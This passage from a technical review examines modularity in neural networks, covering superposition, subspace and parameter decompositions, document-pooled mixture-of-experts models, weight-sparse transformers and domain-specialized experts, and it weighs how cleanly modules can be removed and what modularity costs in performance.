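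If each feature is active 5% of the time, both are active only 0.25% of the time. The average loss is about 0.0008 with sharing and 0.016 without it. If both features are always active, sharing gives four times the loss. The two losses are equal when each feature is active about 57% of the time. Without the ReLU, every active feature would cause a false reading for the other, and sharing would never reduce the loss.

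Elhage and colleagues saw the same shift in trained networks with five features and two dimensions. With dense features, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear how far these findings generalize to real networks.

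### Three features in a plane

For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The directions are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. When one feature is active alone, the ReLU sets the negative readings for the other features to zero, and the network recovers the active feature perfectly.

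Suppose a researcher knows all three directions exactly and wants to delete feature 1. The obvious method is to set the component of h along f₁ to zero. This turns f₂ into (0, √3/2), reducing its squared length from 1 to ¾. The same happens to f₃, so the network now recovers features 2 and 3 at only three quarters of their true strength.

Multiplying the activations by 4/3 would repair this when only one of features 2 and 3 is active. But their directions are now opposite, so if both are equally active they cancel completely. Before the deletion, the network would have recovered both at half strength.

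The damage to any one feature is usually smaller in a large layer, because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. If two unit vectors have a dot product of 0.1, deleting the direction of one removes 1% of the other's squared length. But a module may need many directions. If it spans 100 of a layer's 1,000 dimensions, deleting it removes an average of 10% of the squared length of features whose directions are random relative to it.

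Deleting weights instead of a direction can avoid the damage. If the researcher sets the first column of W to zero, feature 1 never enters h, and features 2 and 3 keep their full length. This works because the toy network receives its features as separate inputs. In the middle of a deep network, features arrive mixed, so no column corresponds to a single feature.

### Shared dimensions and shared tasks

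In superposition, features share dimensions, but this need not prevent tasks from being separable. Suppose a layer has four dimensions and two tasks, each with three features arranged as a triangle in its own plane, and the two planes are at right angles. All six features are in superposition, yet deleting one plane removes one task completely and leaves the other untouched.

Modules can also be inseparable without superposition. If two tasks both depend on whether a digit is even, and one neuron represents only this, there is no superposition, but deleting the neuron harms performance on both tasks.

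Experiments on toy networks suggest that superposition can put features of different tasks in the same subspace. Elhage and colleagues found that features that occur together tend to take perpendicular directions, while features that never occur together tend to take opposite directions. In one experiment, they trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set were always active together. The features within each set took nearly perpendicular directions. Ten perpendicular directions fill a ten-dimensional space, so each set used the whole space. If the two sets belonged to different tasks, nobody could delete one set by removing a subspace without also deleting the other. Features of different tasks often don't occur together, so superposing them may cause the least interference.

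### Recurrent networks that learn many tasks

Real networks may have more room for separable modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separable tasks in networks whose individual neurons serve several tasks. They built on a disagreement about recurrent networks trained on many short tasks modeled on laboratory experiments.

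According to Saha and colleagues, a 2019 study by Yang, Joglekar and colleagues found that some of these networks contain clusters of neurons specialized for particular tasks, and that the clusters depend on the activation function, the nonlinear function each neuron applies. Clusters appeared with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU whose output is always positive, but not with tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo argued in 2024 that such networks reuse dynamical motifs, patterns in how activity evolves over time, across tasks. They also suggested that the structure need not line up with individual neurons.

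Saha and colleagues trained new networks with 256 neurons on 11 of these tasks. They concentrated on two that have little in common. In "Anti", the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in "DM1", it has to report which of two stimuli is stronger. For each neuron they computed

(variance during Anti − variance during DM1) / (variance during Anti + variance during DM1),

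which is 1 or −1 if the neuron's activity varies in only one of the tasks. They counted a neuron as specialized if the size of this number exceeded 0.5. In the softplus network, 74% of the neurons were specialized, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Both networks were more than 95% accurate on every task.

In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, activity in networks trained on two other tasks followed similar paths with ReLU and sigmoid neurons but different ones with tanh neurons. Dorrell and colleagues' energy argument may explain the difference, because it assumes that activations can't be negative, and tanh activations can be.

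### Neurons, rotations and general linear maps

Saha and colleagues looked for modules at three levels. At each level, they multiply the network's activations h by a matrix Q and split the result into three blocks, one for task A, one for task B and a residual for everything else. The levels differ in what Q may do:

1. **Neurons.** Q can only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons.
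2. **Rotated subspaces.** Q can rotate the space, so a block can consist of directions that involve every neuron. The blocks are at right angles to one another.
3. **General linear subspaces.** Q can be any invertible matrix, with a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others. The blocks no longer have to be at right angles.

Every reordering is a special case of a rotation (apart from mirror images), and every rotation is a special case of an invertible map.

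The third level can separate functions that overlap. Suppose task A uses the direction a = (1, 0) and task B uses b = (0.8, 0.6). Deleting a by the usual orthogonal projection leaves b with only 36% of its squared length. But any point in the plane can be written as αa + βb, and setting α to zero deletes a and leaves b intact.

This doesn't work if there are more features than dimensions. In the triangle, f₃ = −f₁ − f₂, so if we write points in terms of f₁ and f₂ and then delete the f₁ part, f₃ becomes −f₂. This spares feature 2 but shifts the damage to feature 3, which the network recovers at half strength.

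For the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained Q together with two simple readouts, so that block A alone could produce the answers to task A and block B alone the answers to task B. At the neuron level, they used either the variance scores or a trained Q. To train Q at this level, they used a matrix of fractions in place of a reordering, then replaced it with the nearest true reordering at the end. They then ran the network on 500 new trials of each task. At every time step, they set one block to zero and converted the result back into ordinary activations.

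They summarized the outcome in a dissociation index:

index = smaller intended drop in accuracy − larger unintended drop,

with negative values counted as zero. It is positive only when the weaker of the two intended effects exceeds the worst collateral damage, so it is a stringent summary of a double dissociation. In a second experiment, a tanh network saw moving colored dots and had to judge either their motion or their color. Accuracy on both started at 87.2%.

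| Block set to zero | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on color |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 ≈ 0.28. This result is stronger than it looks, because the network chooses between two answers, so guessing gives 50% and the index can hardly exceed 0.37. Removing the motion block reduces accuracy on motion almost to guessing and lowers accuracy on color only slightly. The residual also matters, since both tasks lose about 15 points without it.

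| Network and tasks | Neurons | Rotated subspaces | General linear subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, Anti and DM1 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, Anti and DM1 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and color | About 0 | About 0 | 0.28 |

In the tanh network trained on 11 tasks, choosing neurons by their variance scores gave an index of 0.00, and searching for the best set of neurons raised it only to 0.08. The same network showed a clear double dissociation once the search could use directions that mix neurons. Someone who tested only neurons would have concluded that the two tasks were inseparable.

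The separation depends on the tasks having little in common. Saha and colleagues also tried to separate DM1 from two versions that need the same comparison, one with a delay between the stimuli and one in which the network must ignore some of the stimuli. Even with the most favorable settings, the general linear search never gave an index above 0.052 for these pairs, in either kind of network. The softplus network does have specialized neurons, so the obstacle there seems to be shared computation, which no change of axes can remove.

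These experiments test mixed neurons more than superposition. In the motion and color networks, the index stopped rising once each block had 15 to 20 of the 256 dimensions, so the layer had far more dimensions than the two functions needed. A layer with far more features than dimensions would be a harder test.

### Can the search create the separation?

Saha and colleagues specified which tasks their search should separate, and a flexible enough search might find a division that the network doesn't have. They ran two controls on ten motion and color networks. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching as the trained ones had an average index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the original trained maps. The search also failed to separate tasks that share a computation, which shows that flexibility alone doesn't produce a dissociation.

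The ablation is a further safeguard because it measures how the running network performs on new trials. The training objective only requires each block to be sufficient for its own task, not that deleting the block leave performance on the other task intact.

However, the procedure favors dissociation in another way. In the networks trained on 11 tasks, Saha and colleagues estimated the dissociation every 100 training steps and kept the version of Q with the best estimate. They also started the general linear search from the result of the rotation search. The procedure therefore partly determines the order of the levels, and the size of the gap between neurons and subspaces is more informative than its existence.

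It is also uncertain what the separated parts do. The motion block may contain only the evidence about motion, while both tasks use the same machinery to weigh evidence and choose an answer. Deleting the block would then remove an input to a shared procedure. The separation would still allow targeted intervention, but it would not show that the network has two separate procedures.

### Retrieval in vision and language models

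The paper's abstract says that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, dissociate under ablation. But the methods section describes only retrieval tests for these models, and the discussion lists measuring the effect on behavior as a next step. All the ablation evidence comes from the small recurrent networks.

For vision models, Saha and colleagues redrew 800 photographs in 800 artistic styles and trained Q to group images by content in one block and by style in another. They tested it on 100 new photographs in 100 new styles. For each image, they found the 99 nearest neighbors within each block and counted how many shared its style or content. In Swin Base, an image transformer, neighbors in the style block included 16.1 times as many style matches as those in the content block, and neighbors in the content block included 5.3 times as many content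 matches as those in the style block. With rotations, the ratios were 7.2 and 2.6. With sets of neurons, they were 1.10 and 1.02, where 1 means no separation. ResNets were the main exception, with weak style retrieval at every level.

The language results were similar. In the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, the nearest neighbor was the sentence with matching grammar about 16 times as often in the syntactic block as in the semantic block. It was the paraphrase about three times as often in the semantic block as in the syntactic block, though Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share words, which makes them easier to match. Sets of neurons separated grammar from meaning much less well than the blocks did, although Han and colleagues found that larger language models use largely distinct neurons for broader domains.

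Retrieval shows that the information is available in separate directions, but not that the model relies on them. In the motion and color networks, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion evidence well (R² = 0.77, where 1 would be perfect), and another did the same for color. But deleting either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The controls for the vision results rule out the simplest concern, that the search would separate any two sets of labels. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels, the ratios stayed close to 1. The search also failed to separate an image's content from its category, as it should, because the exact digit determines the category. (The paper gives identical content scores, to four decimal places, for this test and the successful one, which may be a copying error.) But none of these controls ran the search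 on an untrained network, so some of the separation may not come from training. Some of the trained maps also stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others, so a block could depend on differences too small to affect the rest of the network.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which divides a trained network into components that add up to its original weights. For each input, the method keeps only the components with the largest estimated influence on the output and trains them to reproduce what the whole network does. A single weight can be split among several components, so components don't have to line up with neurons.

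Each of these components is as large as the whole network, which makes the method expensive. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced them with much smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Given activations h, piece c outputs (v_c·h)u_c, which is u_c scaled by how far h points along v_c. There can be more pieces than dimensions, so the method can in principle handle superposition. In the toy network, the correct pieces are the columns of W, and a researcher would delete one of these columns to remove one feature of the triangle without harming the other two.

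Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this method to a small language model. Their version works as follows:

1. Train a second network to give every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each position in the text. A piece with g = 0 should be unnecessary there.
2. Multiply each piece by a number between g and 1. Choose some of these numbers at random and others adversarially, to change the model's output as much as possible.
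3. Train the pieces and their importances so that the output stays the same anyway, with penalties that keep the number of important pieces small and discourage pieces that are important on many inputs.

The adversarial choices address the same worry about manufactured parts. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for each training example that gives the right output when used alone. These sets would reproduce the model's behavior but reveal nothing about how it works. They fail when the test adds back some of the supposedly unnecessary sets, because the sets interfere with one another.

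The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, or about 28 million without the tables that convert between words and activations. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (July 2026) still described this as the scale the method had recently reached. Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position. Many have a recognizable role. On the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two pieces lowers this to 0.046 and shifts probability to other closing symbols. Without them, the model can apparently still detect that something needs closing but can't identify which kind of bracket.

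The pieces don't yet fully account for the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues keep only the important pieces, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12% of its training. A harmful combination of "unnecessary" pieces found by 20 steps of adversarial search changes the output moderately, but one found by 160 steps changes it drastically. Some of this sensitivity may be unavoidable, since an adversary can combine many small interferences from otherwise inactive circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much robustness a good decomposition needs.

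A small set of pieces can also reproduce a model's prediction without being the whole mechanism behind it. For the prompt "The princess lost her crown", six pieces were enough to make the model predict "her". But when an adversary could switch other pieces back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A set that better withstood this interference needed 150 pieces. Deleting only the six could therefore leave much of the mechanism in place.

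Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, changing the output direction of one piece that responds to the beginning of an emoticon so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. This worked, but ordinary fine-tuning of the same weight matrix on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects. Fine-tuning on only ten examples did better on nearby text but worse on text in general. The researchers say they picked a favorable case, because the model has a few pieces devoted to emoticons.

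A single piece is also much smaller than a module for a whole ability. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping pieces, but they rarely used it, and it can't detect groups whose pieces act at different positions in the text. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* proposes decomposing only the part of a model that handles chosen data. This takes much less computation and may suit removal better, but it would still require testing the model's other abilities afterward.

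### Deleting a module that isn't made of neurons

Removing a group of neurons also removes their rows and columns of weights, which makes the network smaller. Removing a subspace instead means replacing every weight matrix W that takes the layer as input with WP, where P is the matrix that sets the unwanted block to zero and leaves the other blocks unchanged. In a network with 256 neurons, this can change all 65,536 recurrent weights even if the block has only 15 dimensions. Likewise, deleting one piece uvᵀ means subtracting it from a weight matrix, which changes nearly every entry. The module can be switched off precisely, even though no block of weights contains only that module.

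An exception is activations that don't pass through a separate nonlinear function for each neuron, such as those in the stream that connects a transformer's layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can change the axes of such a space and reverse the change in the weights that follow without affecting what the network computes. In principle, an engineer could choose axes that line up a subspace with a few coordinates, then delete those coordinates. But any later layer that writes to the same subspace would need editing too, and the weights that computed the function in earlier layers would still be there.

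## What does modularity cost in performance?

Making modules compete lowered accuracy by about one point on ImageNet-100, and the eigenvalue regularizer lowered it by almost four points on an easier task. These figures are hard to compare because the tasks, networks and baselines all differ. Three recent projects with language models give better evidence, though each leaves part of the performance loss unmeasured.

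### How to measure the cost

A fair test trains a modular model and an ordinary one on the same data with the same amount of computation. If a router runs only some of the modules, the researcher must also choose whether to match total parameters or active parameters, which are the ones used for a given word. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number determines the computation per word. A model with 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, does about as much computation per word as an ordinary model with 1 billion, but it can store far more information, so it should perform better whether or not its modules are useful. A better baseline has the same total and active parameter counts and differs only in the feature that makes the model modular.

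A single modular model gives only one point on the curve of performance against modularity. Most methods have a setting for strength, such as the weight of a penalty, and researchers need to compare performance at several strengths. Suppose one method loses 1 point of accuracy and reaches an n-cut of 6, while another loses 3 points and reaches 4. The first might lose 5 points if pushed to an n-cut of 4, so these results don't show which method loses less accuracy at the same n-cut. If the goal is clean removal, researchers should plot performance against ablation specificity instead, since n-cut can improve when ablation specificity does not.

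The task also has to be hard enough to reveal a loss in accuracy. In Filan and colleagues' fully connected networks, accuracy differed between training methods by only half a percentage point on MNIST, but by almost three points on Fashion-MNIST. If a layer has 256 neurons and the task needs only 50, a training method can make most of the layer useless without lowering accuracy. A task that is far too hard is equally uninformative, because every model scores close to chance.

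### Why a cost is likely, and when it may vanish

One reason to expect modularity to reduce performance is that separate modules can't share work. Suppose each of four tasks needs 80 neurons, of which 60 do the same calculation for all four tasks and 20 are specific to one. A network that shares the 60 needs 60 + 4 × 20 = 140 neurons, while four fully separate modules need 4 × 80 = 320. If the network has only 140 neurons, each separate module gets 35 for a task that needs 80.

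A designer could instead put the 60 common neurons in a shared module and give each task its own module of 20, which brings the total back to 140. Each small module can still be deleted, but that removes only what is specific to its task, and deleting the shared module would harm all four tasks. Both of the routed language models described below have such a shared part.

Routing inputs to separate modules also leaves capacity unused. If a router runs one of four equal modules, three quarters of the neurons are idle for that input. Mixture-of-experts models usually compensate by adding experts, which increases memory use but not the computation per word.

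Modularity should hurt performance less when the network has more neurons than it needs or when the tasks have little in common. It can improve performance if the tasks would otherwise interfere with each other, as in Nowlan and Hinton's vowel experiment, where a mixture of experts beat a single network.

### One pool of experts for each document

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts language model in which small groups of experts can work without the rest. They compared it with a standard model, whose experts specialized in surface features such as prepositions and proper names. Text on every subject contains prepositions, so even a narrow task needs most of the standard model's experts. Without using subject labels, EMO routes all the tokens in a document to experts from one shared pool, on the assumption that a document usually stays within one subject.

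Each layer has 128 experts. One of them processes every token, and the router chooses among the other 127. During training, the router works as follows:

1. Compute the probability of each expert for every token in the document, and average these probabilities over the document.
2. Put the d experts with the highest averages in the document's pool.
3. For each token, set the probabilities of all experts outside the pool to zero and rescale the others so that they sum to one.
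4. Choose among the remaining experts as an ordinary router does.

For example, suppose a document has three tokens, the layer has four experts, and d = 2. The tokens' probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). The averages are about 0.27, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.20, so the pool contains experts 1 and 2. The router would have sent the third token to expert 4, but now has to send it to expert 2.

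The averages cover the whole document, so later words influence which experts process earlier ones. This can't happen when the model generates new text. Benchmark scores are therefore a safer guide than training loss to how much EMO reduces performance.

Balancing the load on experts over only a few documents at a time conflicted with the expert pools and made training unstable, so Wang and colleagues switched to balancing it over the whole batch. Each document can then use few experts as long as the documents together use them all.

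They also drew the pool size d at random for each document, from 8 to 127. The table shows how this affects accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, for models trained on 130 billion tokens.

| Pool size in training | 8 experts kept | 16 kept | 32 kept | 64 kept | All 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 29.6% | 34.4% | 36.6% | 35.6% | 33.6% |
| Random | 33.7% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 37.7% | 38.1% |

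A model trained only with pools of 32 performs worse when it can use all its experts. A standard mixture-of-experts model with the same amount of training scores 37.5%, so a fixed pool would have lowered the score on this test by about 4 points, while pools of random size don't lower it. Random sizes also make the constraint fairly loose, since only about 21% of documents get a pool of 32 experts or fewer. This may be one reason the loss in performance is small.

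### What EMO gains and loses

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. To test small groups of experts, Wang and colleagues set aside some questions from each subject (such as 320 in biology and 1,250 in law on MMLU). They used those questions to rank the experts in each layer by average routing probability, then deleted all but the highest-ranked. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered EMO's accuracy by about 1 point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. The same cuts lowered the standard model's accuracy by about 10 and 15 points. On MMLU, EMO scored 42.8% with all its experts, 41.4% with 32 and 39.9% with 16. A loss of 15 points would leave the standard model at about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

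The groups can also be found with far less data. In a separate trial, a single prompt with a few worked examples was enough. A more elaborate selection method made little difference, and it didn't make small groups work well in the standard model, so the advantage must come from training. EMO's router also matched experts to subjects more closely. Documents on health, politics or film tended to use their own groups of experts, especially in later layers, while in the standard model most pairs of subjects used similar groups.

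Modularity lowers performance when all the experts are available. The table compares the whole models on MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, school math problems (GSM8K), and two averages over other tests.

| Test | Standard, 130 billion tokens | EMO, 130 billion | Standard, 1 trillion | EMO, 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 60.1 | 59.1 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 51.0 | 49.2 | 59.7 | 57.9 |
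| MMLU | 37.5 | 38.1 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 5.2 | 4.2 | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe EMO as matching the standard model, which is fair for MMLU, but EMO is behind on the other four measures at both training lengths. Some of these gaps could be noise. GSM8K, for example, has 1,319 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The 1.8-point gap on written answers is less likely to be noise, because it is based on almost 40,000 questions and is the same size at both training lengths.

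The gaps can also be expressed as an amount of training data. If the standard model's scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, it would have reached EMO's final scores on those four measures after roughly 630 to 660 billion tokens. The gaps are therefore equivalent to about a third of the training data. This is a rough estimate from two points on a curve, and the longer run also included a final phase of 50 billion tokens. On MMLU, EMO scores higher than the standard model. EMO may also be at a small disadvantage, because the researchers tuned the strength of load balancing on the standard model and reused it for EMO.

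They also tried adding modularity late, by training a standard model on 1 trillion tokens and using document pools only in the final 50 billion. This model and the two main ones give a rough curve of the performance lost to modularity.

| When training used document pools | MMLU, 32 experts kept | MMLU, all experts | GSM8K, all experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | About 32% | 42.4% | 13.9% |
| Final phase only | 38.8% | 42.3% | 13.0% |
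| Throughout | 41.4% | 42.8% | 12.0% |

Late training produced about two thirds of the improvement with 32 experts. GSM8K scores fall as modularity rises, but each drop is about one standard error, and MMLU-Pro scores don't follow the same order.

The closest earlier method is ModuleFormer, which Yikang Shen and colleagues introduced in 2023. It rewards a strong statistical link between tokens and experts instead of restricting each document to a pool of experts. Shen and colleagues compared it only with dense models, which have no experts. In Wang and colleagues' reproduction, ModuleFormer did no better than a standard mixture of experts and got much worse when fewer than 40% of the experts remained. They say this agrees with ModuleFormer's published results, but they don't give scores for their reproduction, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the training objective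 and how much from settings.

### Keeping a subset is not the same as deleting one

EMO's tests keep a useful group of experts and delete the others, which shows whether, for example, 32 experts are enough to answer biology questions. Wang and colleagues did not try to remove biology from the model by deleting those 32 and keeping the other 96. They suggest that developers could switch off groups associated with gambling or adult content, or restrict access to biomedical ones, but present this as future work.

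The 96 remaining experts might still contain a lot of biology knowledge. More than half of the training documents had pools of at least 64 experts, so biology texts could have trained many experts outside the top 32. The attention layers and the expert that processes every token would also remain, and they may contain some of the knowledge.

Two results provide some evidence that abilities are concentrated in particular experts. The accuracy of randomly chosen groups fell quickly to chance as the groups got smaller. On specific subjects, small groups matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch, but they did worse than those models on MMLU's "other" category, which mixes unrelated subjects. Wang and colleagues leave this category out of their averages because it doesn't test a specific subject. Neither result shows what the model can do after someone deletes the biology group.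 The clean-removal checklist requires that test, along with a check on closely related subjects.

### Transformers with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers without experts or a router. Most of the weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the fraction of nonzero weights, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, leaving about one in four nonzero.

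This differs from pruning a finished network, because the network has to learn its task with few connections. A weight that is zero at one step can also become nonzero later, since training still computes updates for every weight.

Gao and colleagues tested the models, which were trained on Python code, on 20 simple choices, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could keep the loss below a target while every other part of the model was held at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

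The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark opened the string, and another records whether it was single or double. An attention head then copies this information to the end of the string. Understanding a circuit can reveal its weaknesses. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause errors. The model did make these errors, and so did similarly capable dense models.

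Deleting the circuits severely harmed performance on the tasks they served, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. Showing that they can be removed cleanly would also require measuring the harm to the network's other abilities. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only nine. Some of these components also respond to other things in ordinary code, so deleting them could damage other abilities.

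*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines the remaining weights one at a time and reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of them, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, which complicates deleting a single circuit.

### The price of sparse weights

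Comparing circuits at equal loss doesn't show how large or sparse a model had to be to reach that loss, so Gao and colleagues also varied the size and sparsity of their models. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, enlarging the network gave smaller circuits and better predictions. A larger network has more places for the same number of connections, so training can find a better arrangement, and each neuron has fewer connections on average.

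A developer can therefore recover lost performance with a larger network, but training one takes a lot of resources. At a sparsity of 1 in 1,000, a model with 1 million nonzero weights has 1 billion possible weight positions, and training stores an update and the algorithm's running averages for each. Gao and colleagues call these models extremely inefficient to train and deploy and think they are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

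They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead of replacing them. They report preliminary results from training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. This approach would avoid the performance cost, since developers could keep using the dense model, but that model would be no more modular than before.

### Experts modeled on brain networks

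AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, chose the modules' jobs in advance. They started with a finished language model and made four copies of every transformer block, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A router sends each token to one copy in each layer, so the computation per token stays close to the original model's, but the blocks take up about four times as much memory. Training has three stages:

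1. Train the experts on 3,055 worked examples. Another language model has labeled each sentence with one of the four domains, and the tokens in that sentence go to the matching expert.
2. Freeze the experts and train only the router on the same examples.
3. Train the whole model on 939,000 general examples without domain labels.

The experts stayed specialized after the third stage, although nothing in the loss required it. In Llama-based models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two sets of math problems. Removing the social expert slightly improved it, which suggests some interference between experts.

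Other effects were less selective. Removing the language expert caused large drops on all the benchmarks, probably because it handles most tokens in the early layers. On BBH, a varied set of reasoning problems, some groups of questions depended on several experts. The ablations show that the logic expert is necessary for math, but they do not show a double dissociation between all four domains. Because all four experts began as copies of the same capable blocks, brief retraining might restore some math ability after the logic expert is removed.

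The researchers compared their model with two controls trained on the same data. One was the ordinary model, and the other had four experts per layer but no early training to specialize them. The table shows each model's average score across eight benchmarks.

| Base model | Ordinary | Four unspecialized experts | Four specialized experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 31.6 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
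| SmolLM2, 360 million | 38.5 | 39.0 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 41.5 | 38.8 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 53.4 | 51.1 | 52.2 |

In the Llama models, dividing the blocks among four experts lowers scores by 2.4 to 2.7 points, and specializing the experts recovers about half of that. At the two model sizes, the specialized models score 1.4 and 1.2 points below the ordinary ones, and do worse on seven of the eight benchmarks each time. AlKhamissi and colleagues say their model matches or exceeds these baselines, which overstates its performance against the ordinary Llama models.

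Further training can change which model scores higher. After both 1-billion-parameter Llama models were trained on human preferences between answers, the specialized model averaged 26.8 on four benchmarks, compared with 25.4 for the ordinary one. The project page for *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026) also reports higher scores with at most one expert removed, but these are inflated because the choice of what to remove was based on the test scores themselves.

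The method also depends on copying whole blocks. When the experts had separate feed-forward layers but shared attention, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model specialized, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model did not. Because every model began with ordinary pretraining, the experiments can't show how much performance a model would lose if these domains were kept separate from the start.

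### The methods compared

The table gives one result for each of the main training methods in this reference. A cost in points is a loss of accuracy or benchmark score against the closest available baseline. The measures of modularity differ, so the rows don't form a ranking, and a method may show no loss only because the task was easy.

| Method | Scale | Gain in modularity | Performance cost | Removal tested? |
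|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout added to pruning (Filan and colleagues) | VGG image classifier | n-cut lower by 1.79 | 0.4 points | No |
| Pruning a vision transformer (Zhang) | DeiT-III, at 70% sparsity | Modularity gap doubled | 1.2 points | No |
| Pruning neurons, then connections (Patil and colleagues) | Two-digit classifiers | Full separation in 33 of 36 trials | Accuracy stayed at 99% or higher | No |
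| Penalty on long connections, with swaps (Liu and colleagues) | Addition modulo 59 | 3 visible modules | 0 points | Yes; accuracy fell to 34% or less |
| Learned neuron positions (Wołczyk and colleagues) | Two ten-class image tasks | 12 points more accuracy after division | 0 points | Yes; no measured loss on the other task |
| Topographic loss (Rathi and colleagues) | About the size of GPT-2 small | Moran's I higher by 0.37 | Text loss higher by 0.109 | No |
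| Eigenvalue penalty (Filan and colleagues) | Small classifiers | n-cut lower by 1.60 | 3.8 points | No |
| Clusterability loss with fixed groups (Golechha and colleagues) | 271,424 parameters | Clusterability of 0.99 | No clear loss | Yes; no extra specialization |
| Sparse competitive modules (Rossigneux and Haroun) | 100 image classes | Mutual information higher by 0.61 | 0.9 points | Yes; other classes lost at least 9 points |
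| Document pools (Wang and colleagues) | 14 billion parameters | 9 points less lost with 25% of experts | 1.9 points on GSM8K | No |
| Weight-sparse transformers (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits 16 times smaller | Very inefficient training | Yes, for the circuit's own task |
| Brain-inspired experts (AlKhamissi and colleagues) | 3-billion-parameter base model | One expert for each of 4 domains | 1.2 points | Yes; selective for math, not for language |
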